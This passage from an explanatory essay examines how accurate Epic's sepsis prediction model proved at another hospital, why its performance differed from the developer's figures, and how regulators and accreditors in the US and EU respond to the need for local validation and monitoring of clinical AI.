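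At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so an alert was right 12% of the time. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of all cases. By Bayes' rule, an alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, from about 1:14 to about 1:7. The flagged patients included 183 with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

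Some of the gap between the two sets of figures may come from differences in how the ground truth was defined. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, and researchers who define its presence or onset differently will get different error rates for the same alerts. The model was also being used on new patients in a new hospital, a case of distribution shift. Either way, doctors at another hospital needed records of their own patients to learn how accurate the model was there, because neither the developer's figures nor an explanation of a single alert could have told them.

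The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. In voluntary guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI asked hospitals to keep monitoring the quality of the AI tools they use. Both steps fit the reliabilist view that a good record justifies belief only over the range of cases it covers.

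European law will put more of the duty on developers. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to train and test them on data that suit the setting where people will use them. For AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, the amended Act on EUR-Lex postpones this and the other high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market are exempt here too, and a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.
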